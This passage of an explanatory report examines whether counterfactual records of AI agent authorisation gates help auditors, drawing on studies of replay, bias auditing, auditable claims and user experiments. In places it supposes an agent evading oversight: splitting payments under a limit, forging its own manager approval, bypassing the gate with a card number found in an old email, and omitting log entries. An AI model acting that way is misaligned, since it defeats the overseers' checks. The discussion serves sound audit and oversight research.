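An auditor can't tell from a log that contains only verdicts whether the €3,900 payment that the gate permitted was a close call. If the company also kept the facts and the old version of the gate, the auditor can run the search and get the same information that a counterfactual record would have contained. How much the record adds therefore depends mainly on what else the company kept.

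### Three logs compared

A verdict-only log identifies each request and gives its verdict. A replay log also keeps the facts the gate received and a working copy of the gate. A counterfactual record adds the changes that would have reversed the verdict. The table shows which questions an auditor could answer about a permitted payment. Its last column assumes that the gate is no longer available, because otherwise the counterfactual record can do everything a replay log can.

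| Question | Verdicts only | Facts and gate kept | Reversing changes kept, gate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the verdict? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How close was it to a denial? | No | Yes, after a search | Yes |
| Did the vendor's country decide it? | No | Yes, after a re-run | Only if the company tested the country |
| Is the stated margin correct? | No margin stated | Yes, after a search | No |
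| Did other payments bypass the gate? | No | No | No |

If a gate always gives the same verdict for the same facts, its reversing changes follow from the facts and the policy. Let M be the full list of minimal changes, x the facts and D the gate. Then

*H(M | x, D) = 0,*

where H is the uncertainty about M that remains for someone who has x and D. For that person, the record contains no new information.

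A counterfactual record can save an auditor work, though not much computing. At two milliseconds per search, about the speed of Chowdary and Sural's faster version, finding a change for each of a million denials would take 33 minutes. The larger saving is that the auditor can sort the log by margin straight away, without getting an old version of the gate running again.

The record also commits the company to an answer. If an entry from November gives a margin of €100, the company can't claim a year later that nobody could have known how close the payment was. If the company had to fix its selection rule in advance, it also can't later switch to a change that makes it look better.

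According to *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), replay requires enough of the information relevant to the authorisation to check the decision again, but not a copy of the whole world. The sample record in *Faramesh* contains the policy version, the verdict, and hashes of the action and of the system's state. Replaying the sample decision gives the original verdict, to wait for human approval, but replaying it with a stricter policy or a changed state gives a denial. To repeat this, an auditor needs the original action and state as well as their hashes.

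Even a perfect replay can't show what an agent would have done after a different verdict. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes four tool calls with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The gate in use let all four through. A stricter gate that stopped the agent at any score above 0.94 would have blocked the third call. If the log records only that the run caused harm, an auditor can't tell whether the harm came before or after that call.

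The problem is worse if the gate refuses a call and lets the agent try again, because the log doesn't show how the agent would have responded to the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found in one test that a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two such gates. They then restored saved copies of the system and reran only the runs that the new gates would have interrupted. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. A counterfactual record has the same limitation as the log, since it can show that the gate would have refused a payment of €4,001, but not whether the agent would then have split the payment in two.

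### The nearest direct comparison

*Brain API* compares its decision record with the log of an ordinary admission controller, a gate that accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. Its developer posed six questions:

1. Did the system admit the request?
2. Which option served it?
3. What else did the system consider?
4. Why did it reject each alternative it rejected?
5. Was a compliant alternative available?
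6. Can someone re-derive the decision and check it?

The decision record was enough to answer all six questions, while the log was enough for only the first and fourth. Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions. Three of the four that could not be answered from the log are about a choice between alternatives, and an admission controller never receives alternatives. The rules also barred the auditor from re-running the gate or seeing the policy, so the comparison excludes a replay log by design. None of the questions is about how close a decision was.

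For the sixth question, the developer re-derived all ten decisions tested by confirming that the system had selected the highest-ranked option among those marked as passing the policy. This is a narrower check than the re-run the question seems to describe. The developer did not apply the policy again, so an option wrongly marked as passing would have gone unnoticed.

The ten decisions contain something close to a counterfactual. In each, the system chose between a compliant and a non-compliant sample of the same kind of object, and the record kept the rejected sample with the rule it broke. However, nobody checked whether the difference between the two samples was minimal. No auditors took part, and *Brain API* leaves to future work the question of whether practitioners can use the record.

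### When the auditor can't run the gate

The record becomes more valuable when the gate is no longer available. Suppose a company uses another firm's language model as its gate, and the model permits a payment. At the time, the company runs the same request 20 times and gets 11 permits. A verdict-only log would show an ordinary permit, but these counts show that the outcome was close to a coin toss, with a true permit rate between about 32% and 77%.

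Once the other firm withdraws the model, however, the auditor can't check the saved counts or run new tests. If the company tested only changes to the amount, the auditor can't tell from its records whether the vendor's country mattered. A company with such a gate should therefore agree with its auditor in advance on which facts to test for each decision.

Past decisions can partly replace a lost gate. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, define a necessity score for a fact X that had the value x when the system approved a request:

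*necessity = P(refused if X had been x′ | X = x, approved, k).*

Here x′ is a less favourable value and k stands for other known facts about the case. In their loan example, one successful applicant's credit history has a necessity score of 53%, meaning there is a 53% probability that a worse history would have led to a refusal. Under certain conditions, this score can be estimated or bounded from past inputs and outputs alone. But the estimate describes cases like the applicant's rather than this particular decision, and it depends on assumptions about which facts affect which others. If the gate is available, an auditor could re-run it once with only the fact in question changed and see whether the decision changes.

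An outside auditor may have no access to the gate even while it is running, and in that case a counterfactual does provide new information. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who can only submit cases and receive verdicts with explanations, and who wants to know whether a particular fact can ever change a verdict. If the model adds up weighted facts, one counterfactual is enough, for the same reason that it lets an outsider copy the model. The smallest change that flips the verdict, measured by straight-line distance, reveals the weights, and a fact that stays the same has no weight. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of cases that differ only in that fact, but this takes many queries if the fact rarely changes a verdict.

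This shortcut fails for the payment gate. The nearest change there might leave out the vendor's country simply because a different change was smaller.

Yadav and colleagues also assume that the model's owner tells the truth. The auditor can easily check that a counterfactual flips the verdict, but can't always check that it is the closest change that does. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) does not assume honesty, and lets users pool all the verdicts and explanations they receive to look for contradictions. It shows that this can take an enormous number of queries when a model has many inputs. An auditor who can have either a full set of counterfactuals or access to the gate should choose access.

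### How close were the decisions?

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 payments to verified vendors that the gate permitted without a manager's approval and sorts them by margin. The limit is €4,000.

| Amount | Margin | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| €3,900.01 to €4,000 | Up to €100 | 90 |
| €3,800.01 to €3,900 | €100 to €200 | 12 |
| €3,800 or less | €200 or more | 898 |

The €3,900 payment from earlier is one of the 12. If the limit had no influence on the amounts, two neighbouring bands this narrow should contain similar numbers of payments. If each of the 102 payments in them was equally likely to fall in either band, the chance of finding at least 90 in the upper one would be

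*P = [C(102, 90) + C(102, 91) + … + C(102, 102)] / 2¹⁰² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶,*

where C(102, k) is the number of ways to choose k payments out of 102. That is less than one in a quadrillion, so chance alone is not a credible explanation.

The calculation treats the payments as independent, but they may not be. If 80 of them are the same monthly cleaning fee of €3,950 for 80 branches, the cluster reflects one contract. Vendors also like to set prices just below a round number. An employee might also have negotiated a €4,100 quote down to €3,990 to avoid waiting for a manager, which would have saved the company money.

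The auditor can test these explanations. Several payments against one invoice would suggest splitting. If the company raises the limit to €5,000 and the cluster moves to just below it, someone is responding to the limit, but it could be the agent, an employee or the vendors. Payments that managers approved would show whether many invoices normally fall just above €4,000.

The margins help the auditor decide where to look first. If the lower band is a fair guide, about 78 of the 90 payments need some explanation, and the auditor can read 90 invoices instead of 1,000. But the cluster doesn't show whether any of the 90 are improper, or which ones.

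The margins also do not show that the other 910 payments are harmless, because they measure only how far each payment is from breaking the rule. Splitting the €4,200 invoice in half would leave two payments with margins of about €1,900 each, which look routine. A fraudulent invoice for €1,500 would have a margin of about €2,500.

In this example, the auditor doesn't need counterfactual records, since subtracting each amount from €4,000 gives the same table. The records are more useful when there are many limits. If 40 departments have limits between €500 and €20,000, and some of those limits changed during the year, payments just below them will be scattered across the range of amounts. Sorting the records by margin groups these payments together. The records are also more useful for a learned gate, which has no written limit to subtract from.

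### Did an improper factor decide it?

A small margin doesn't reveal which facts brought a decision so close to the line. To find out whether an improper fact was responsible, an auditor can change that fact and run the decision again. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, does this for systems that score job applicants and advance those above a threshold. The audit sets the facts about an applicant's sex, race and age to a baseline, leaves qualifications alone, and measures

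*shift = original score − score with the baseline values.*

If replacing the protected facts with baseline values also changes the verdict, the verdict depended on those facts. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3, enough to advance, with the baseline values.

Without access to a real hiring system, Barach trained a model on census data and used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for advancing to the next stage. Changing the protected facts reversed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. The table shows how well four measures ranked the reversed decisions above the others. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

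| Decisions ranked by | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected facts' share of all influence on the score | 0.265 |

Closeness to the threshold did fairly well because a decision near it is easier to reverse. But it can't distinguish applicants whose sex or race put them near the threshold from those whose qualifications did. The last measure did worse than guessing because protected facts can dominate the score of an applicant who had no chance of advancing anyway.

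An auditor with both scores for each decision can list every applicant who lost a place because of the protected facts, since the two scores together show whether the verdict changed. These applicants account for 0.9% of decisions. Barach emphasises how much reviewing time the method saves. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these applicants, while reviewing by group found only 6%. But calculating a shift requires both scores, so an auditor who can rank decisions by shift can also list all the affected applicants.

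The other 7.1% of decisions that changed involved applicants who advanced but would have been rejected with the baseline values. This is surprising, because the baseline is supposed to favour applicants, and it needs explaining before anyone relies on these counts.

The method also misses indirect influence. Before any correction, women advanced at 8% of the rate for men. Reversing every flagged decision raised this to 45%, well short of the 80% threshold in a US rule of thumb for discrimination. Barach attributes the remaining gap to facts such as education and working hours, which the audit left unchanged although they are correlated with sex. Similarly, an auditor of the payment gate would miss the country's influence if it acted through a vendor risk tier.

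A record of only the smallest change is a poor substitute for this kind of test because it may leave out the fact the auditor suspects of affecting decisions. The auditor should have the company test that fact on every decision. For 1,000 payments, this takes 1,000 further runs of the gate.

### Did similar cases have similar margins?

Two requests can receive the same verdict but be treated differently. Suppose a learned gate permits a €2,000 payment to each of two verified vendors, but would have permitted up to €9,000 for the first and only €2,100 for the second. A log that records only verdicts shows two permits, but not that the second vendor's payment will be denied if its price rises by more than 5%.

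If the gate always gives the same verdict for the same facts, requests with identical facts have identical margins. The two vendors must therefore differ in some fact that the gate received. The auditor can find that fact by putting the first vendor's values into the second vendor's request, first one at a time and then in combination, and measuring the margin each time. The cause might be ten years of paid invoices, which seems reasonable, or the vendor's country, which may not be.

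The comparison works only if both margins use the same units and let the same facts vary. It is weaker evidence when the gate is learned and its owner may be dishonest. Slack and colleagues' attack made the average distance to a reversal look equal for two groups while letting the owner secretly favour one.

### Questions that come up later

Some questions occur to an investigator only after something has gone wrong. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, built a tool called soid to answer such questions. Starting from a program and the log of what it did, the investigator describes a changed situation and asks whether the program might have, or always would have, acted in a certain way. The tool traces every path the program could take in that situation, and a solver checks the resulting logic. One answer can cover a whole range of situations, such as every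 position of a car between two points.

The researchers tested soid on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without the right of way entered a junction because another car was signalling a right turn, but the other car went straight on and they collided. The researchers trained three versions of the self-driving car: a standard one with a heavy penalty for crashing, an impatient one with a reward only for speed, and a "pathological" one with a large reward for crashes. All three drove into the junction, so an auditor can't tell them apart by that action alone, but can by the answers to two further questions.

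| Car | Might it have stayed still with a different turn signal? | Might it have stayed still if the other car's position could differ too? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Answering the first question took about eight seconds per car, and the second took between two and five minutes.

A record of the smallest change that would have reversed the decision could easily have misled the investigator here. For the pathological car, that change would have been a different position for the other car, which looks like caution. The investigator would find this suspicious only if they also knew that the turn signal made no difference. To learn that, they need to be able to ask new questions, so the facts and the program are more useful than any answer stored in advance.

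Many gates can't meet the tool's requirements. The tool requires an accurate log and a program that always behaves the same way in the same situation, and it doesn't yet support deep neural networks. It would suit a gate with written rules far better than one built on a language model.

Judson and colleagues also examined a program that classified a patient as low risk. Its decision tree was correct, but the program was written for kilograms and metres and received pounds and inches, so it calculated a body mass index that was much too low. In about four seconds, soid found that a different weight would have led to a high-risk classification. A search of the decision tree alone would have missed the fault, which was in the code that supplied the tree's input.

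Even so, an auditor can spot a mistake from this answer only if they know that the patient's real weight should already have counted as high risk. A reversing change explains why the gate gave its verdict, but to judge whether the verdict was right, an auditor needs evidence from outside the gate, such as a medical examination or, for a payment, the goods that arrived.

### Actions that never reached the gate

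An auditor usually wants to check a claim about all of an agent's actions, such as "a manager approves every payment above €4,000". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a conclusion. For the payment claim, the first three might be the policy payments-7, the agent's payments in November, and records from the gate, the approvals system and the bank.

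The auditor can then conclude that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided. A single payment of €4,200 contradicts the claim if the approvals log is complete and contains no approval for it. If the company has lost that part of the log, the payment is undecided, because a manager may have approved it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* instead treats missing evidence as a failure of authorisation. That makes sense for a gate that controls whether money is released, but an auditor who reported every lost record as a violation would sometimes be wrong.

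Supporting the claim is much harder than contradicting it, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out three conditions.

**Someone outside the company must also have a record of the actions.** Suppose the gate's log contains 1,000 payments for November and the bank statement shows 1,003. Either three payments bypassed the gate or someone removed their entries, so the log has no verdict to reverse or margin to examine for them. Without the bank statement, the auditor would see only 1,000 consistent entries. The paper proves that an auditor who relies only on records from the company under audit can never soundly conclude that the claim is true, because any records that fit an honest month also fit a month with one additional payment that the company left out.

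**The approval must cover the specific action.** In the paper's example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The click doesn't count because the server that issues permissions has no record of permission to send that document to that address. For a payment, the approval should come from a system the agent doesn't control and specify the vendor and the amount. Otherwise, the agent may have written "manager approval: yes" itself, and a counterfactual in which the payment depends on this approval is no more reliable than the entry.

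**The log must be complete as well as unaltered.** Hash chains and signatures reveal changes to existing entries, but they can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. In an experiment the paper cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log written by the software that ran an agent. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

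The gate is also harder to bypass if the payment service refuses anything without a permit from it, as B suggests. In tests of *Faramesh*, which works this way, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. Valid permits accounted for 99.93% of attempts in normal operation. *Faramesh* attributes the remaining attempts, roughly 7 in 10,000, to deliberately introduced faults and malformed requests. The protection covers only services that check for the permit. If the agent finds a company credit card number in an old email and uses it on a vendor's website, the purchase will appear on the card statement but not in the gate's log.

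## Do people judge decisions better when shown counterfactuals?

People generally like counterfactual explanations, and in some experiments the explanations make them slightly better at predicting what a system will decide. There is much less evidence that counterfactuals help people notice wrong decisions, which is what an auditor needs to do. Few studies test these explanations on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user testing, and *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) still cites the same review for this point.

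### Judges who set the counterfactual aside

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green et al., 2022) studied eight sitting US state court judges. The judges worked with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. A matrix turns the scores into one of six recommendations, from least to most restrictive. All eight came from districts that already used the tool, and they averaged 16 years on the bench.

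For each hypothetical defendant, the judge read the charge, the risk factors and the recommendation, then made a release decision while thinking aloud. The researchers then showed the judge which single changes to the risk factors would have altered the recommendation, such as one fewer missed court date. The judge could then revise the decision, so each judge's first decision served as the comparison. The judges reviewed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

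At first, the judges nearly always took the changes for new facts about the defendant and revised their decisions. Some saw one list of changes that led to a stricter recommendation and another that led to a milder one, and asked which list described the real defendant. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them. The judge whose words became the paper's title reasoned that nothing about the defendant had changed. Another felt "more firmly convinced" of being right. Only one could imagine using the counterfactuals, and said that a small change that moved the recommendation by several steps would raise doubts about the tool's arithmetic.

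Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges extra training. These judges could then explain what the counterfactuals meant, but this made no difference to their decisions. The researchers suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, whereas these counterfactuals altered a criminal history that the defendant could no longer change.

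The judges' reason for ignoring the counterfactuals does not apply to an auditor, who has to assess the gate rather than decide what to do with a defendant. How the gate responds to a changed request is directly relevant to that assessment. The initial misreading is more worrying, because someone skimming hundreds of entries could easily take a line such as "vendor verified: yes" for a fact. The record could prevent this by repeating the true value beside each change, as in "vendor verified: yes (was no)".

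The study can't show how common these reactions are, because it had only eight judges and one way of displaying the counterfactuals. The cases also had no known right answers, so it is unclear whether ignoring the counterfactuals made any decision worse.

### When people follow the counterfactual too closely

A record that names one change gives the reader something concrete to check, but after checking it the reader may not ask what else could have changed the verdict. The closest test of this is in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). People recruited online acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in four skills. The counsellor chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star, and tried to get the student accepted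 in as few semesters as possible.

Some explanations were counterfactuals, which gave one set of ratings that would have succeeded. Others were "reason codes", a ranked list of the three most important skills. The software that produced the explanations did not know the course timetable. Following the counterfactual took two semesters in some cases and three in others, where a different choice of courses would have taken two. The table covers two experiments, with 100 and 102 people.

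| Explanation | Applications accepted | Average semesters, advice fits timetable | Average semesters, advice doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Showing two counterfactuals produced significantly more acceptances than reason codes, but showing one did not. When the advice didn't fit the timetable, successful plans averaged 2.90 semesters, which means that roughly nine in ten took the slow route, compared with only about half with reason codes. Participants had a reason to look for the faster route because it paid a bonus of five cents instead of one.

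When only one of the two counterfactuals fitted the timetable, most people chose it, and they finished sooner than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). They could choose well between the options they were shown, but rarely looked for a third. About three-quarters still preferred the counterfactuals.

Narrowed attention is only one possible explanation. Unlike reason codes, counterfactuals don't show which skills matter most, so people who saw them and wanted another route had less information to use. Participants' comments do suggest that attention played a part, because they mentioned the time pressure less often when they had counterfactuals. A cleaner test would give two groups the same information and highlight one alternative for only one group, but none of the experiments described here does this.

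Auditors, like the counsellors who knew the timetable, often have information that the gate lacks, but a log that names a single change might discourage them from using it. Listing the reasons for the verdict beside the change would make this less likely. But more detail doesn't always help. In another experiment with 100 people, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced the ranked list with a bar chart of how much each skill counted. Acceptances did not rise significantly, and plans took slightly longer when the most important skill was available only in later semesters. Again, about three-quarters of people preferred the more detailed version.

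### Predicting what the system will do

Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations help people learn how a system behaves. They showed 127 people an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive, based on units of alcohol, weight, drinking time, sex and whether the drinker had eaten. In the first half, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 drinkers and then saw the correct answer. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation. In the second half, participants judged 40 new drinkers without any help. The table gives average accuracy over both halves and total scores on two questionnaires.

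| Group | What they saw | Correct | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group did better than the group without explanations, but by fewer than two drinkers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either. The counterfactual group had a much clearer advantage over the causal group in satisfaction and trust, but was not significantly ahead of the group without explanations on either measure.

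The gain was probably small partly because the app combined five facts. Knowing that John would have passed with 3 units doesn't help much in predicting the result for someone who weighs less or drank faster. Whichever type of explanation they saw, people predicted best from facts with only two possible values, such as sex, and improved with practice only on those. If the same is true of payments, auditors will learn more easily from "vendor verified" than from a margin in euros, at least when a learned gate weighs the amount against other facts. A fixed limit of €4,000 should be easier to learn because it is the same for every payment.

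Earlier research also gives one reason to store counterfactuals instead of leaving readers to work them out. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people were slower and less accurate when judging whether changing an input would change a system's recommendation than when predicting the recommendation from the inputs. Participants also found the first task harder.

Other studies differ on what counterfactuals improve. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* cites a study in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve predictions. It also cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved predictions but did not reliably make people feel more confident. Whether auditors find the records helpful would therefore be weak evidence of whether the records improve their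 judgments.

### Noticing a wrong verdict

A reader can predict a gate's verdicts perfectly and still miss its mistakes. Someone who has learned that the refund gate refuses refunds of exactly $500 will expect the refusal and may not notice that the company's requirement allows that amount. A counterfactual shows the gate's limit, but the reader still has to compare that limit with the requirement.

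van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, came closer to testing this. Healthy volunteers imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose insulin doses with the help of a system whose advice was sometimes wrong. One kind of explanation gave a rule and its opposite: the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, but would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. This is very close to a counterfactual. Another kind described similar past situations, and a control group received no explanation.

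The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But neither kind of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. According to Warren and colleagues, the people who saw rules could identify the decisive fact more easily and felt they understood the system better, but they were no better at predicting its advice. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that explanations of single decisions don't convey the reasoning behind those decisions.

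An explanation that leads readers to accept more verdicts can improve their overall accuracy even as they catch fewer errors. Suppose an auditor reviews two versions of a log of 1,000 verdicts, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Ordinary log | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts caught | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts questioned | 98 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.4% | 93.9% |

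These numbers are invented, but they show why a study of auditors has to count the missed errors separately.

Counterfactuals might also make a doubtful rule look justified. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also learned that the prediction would have been higher if any one of nine facts had been different, for instance if Tom had owned an office plant. In a first experiment with 93 people, those who saw the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes as a way to earn more than those who saw only the prediction. They gave the facts no more weight as predictors of salary, so the counterfactuals seem to have changed their beliefs about causes.

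A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the result and tested a remedy. A note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, lowered the recommendations to the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals. An auditor could make a similar mistake by treating the gate's dependence on a vendor's country as evidence that the country affects the risk of fraud. The record could include a one-line note that the changes describe the gate's behaviour, not the causes of fraud. The experiment doesn't show whether people neglect causes that an explanation leaves out, because every fact had its own counterfactual.

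Some evidence is more encouraging. Warren and colleagues cite research in which explanations of how a changed input would alter the outcome helped people spot unfair treatment in individual cases more than other kinds of explanation did. Upadhyay and colleagues cite Lee and Chew's study of clinical decisions, in which people shown counterfactuals were less likely to rely too heavily on an AI system than people shown explanations that listed important facts. A clinician checking a system's advice has more in common with an auditor than a rejected applicant does. But the study compared two kinds of explanation, so it does not establish that counterfactuals are better than a plain log.

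### How far the results apply to auditors

An auditor would work under very different conditions from the people in these experiments. The volunteers in the drink-driving study judged 80 cases in about 28 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds each. At that speed, an auditor would need nearly six hours to read 1,000 payments. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, but a working gate may make only a few mistakes in a thousand verdicts, and an auditor who has found nothing wrong in the first 500 may stop looking carefully. A tendency to accept plausible explanations could do more damage under those conditions.

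Auditors also have advantages. They can check a suspicious entry against an invoice or a contract, and they can practise with the records for weeks instead of an hour. Software can sort the log by margin first, so they needn't read every counterfactual. Many gates use fixed written rules, which are easier to learn than a formula that combines five facts. Effect sizes in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much auditors would gain. The gap between liking an explanation and performing better with it is more likely to carry over to auditors, because it appeared in several quite different tasks.

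Only a trial with auditors can settle the question, and none appears to have been published. Researchers could plant errors in a log and give it to auditors either with or without counterfactuals. Both versions should list the rules that each denied request failed, since comparing counterfactuals with bare verdicts would exaggerate their value. The planted errors should include some that a counterfactual could expose, such as a limit that uses the wrong comparison, and some that it could not, such as an out-of-date vendor list.

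The trial need not be large. Suppose auditors catch half of the planted errors with the ordinary log and 65% with counterfactuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166*

judgements of planted errors. With ten errors in each log, that is 17 auditors per version. The true number would be somewhat higher, because an auditor who misses one error is more likely to miss others.
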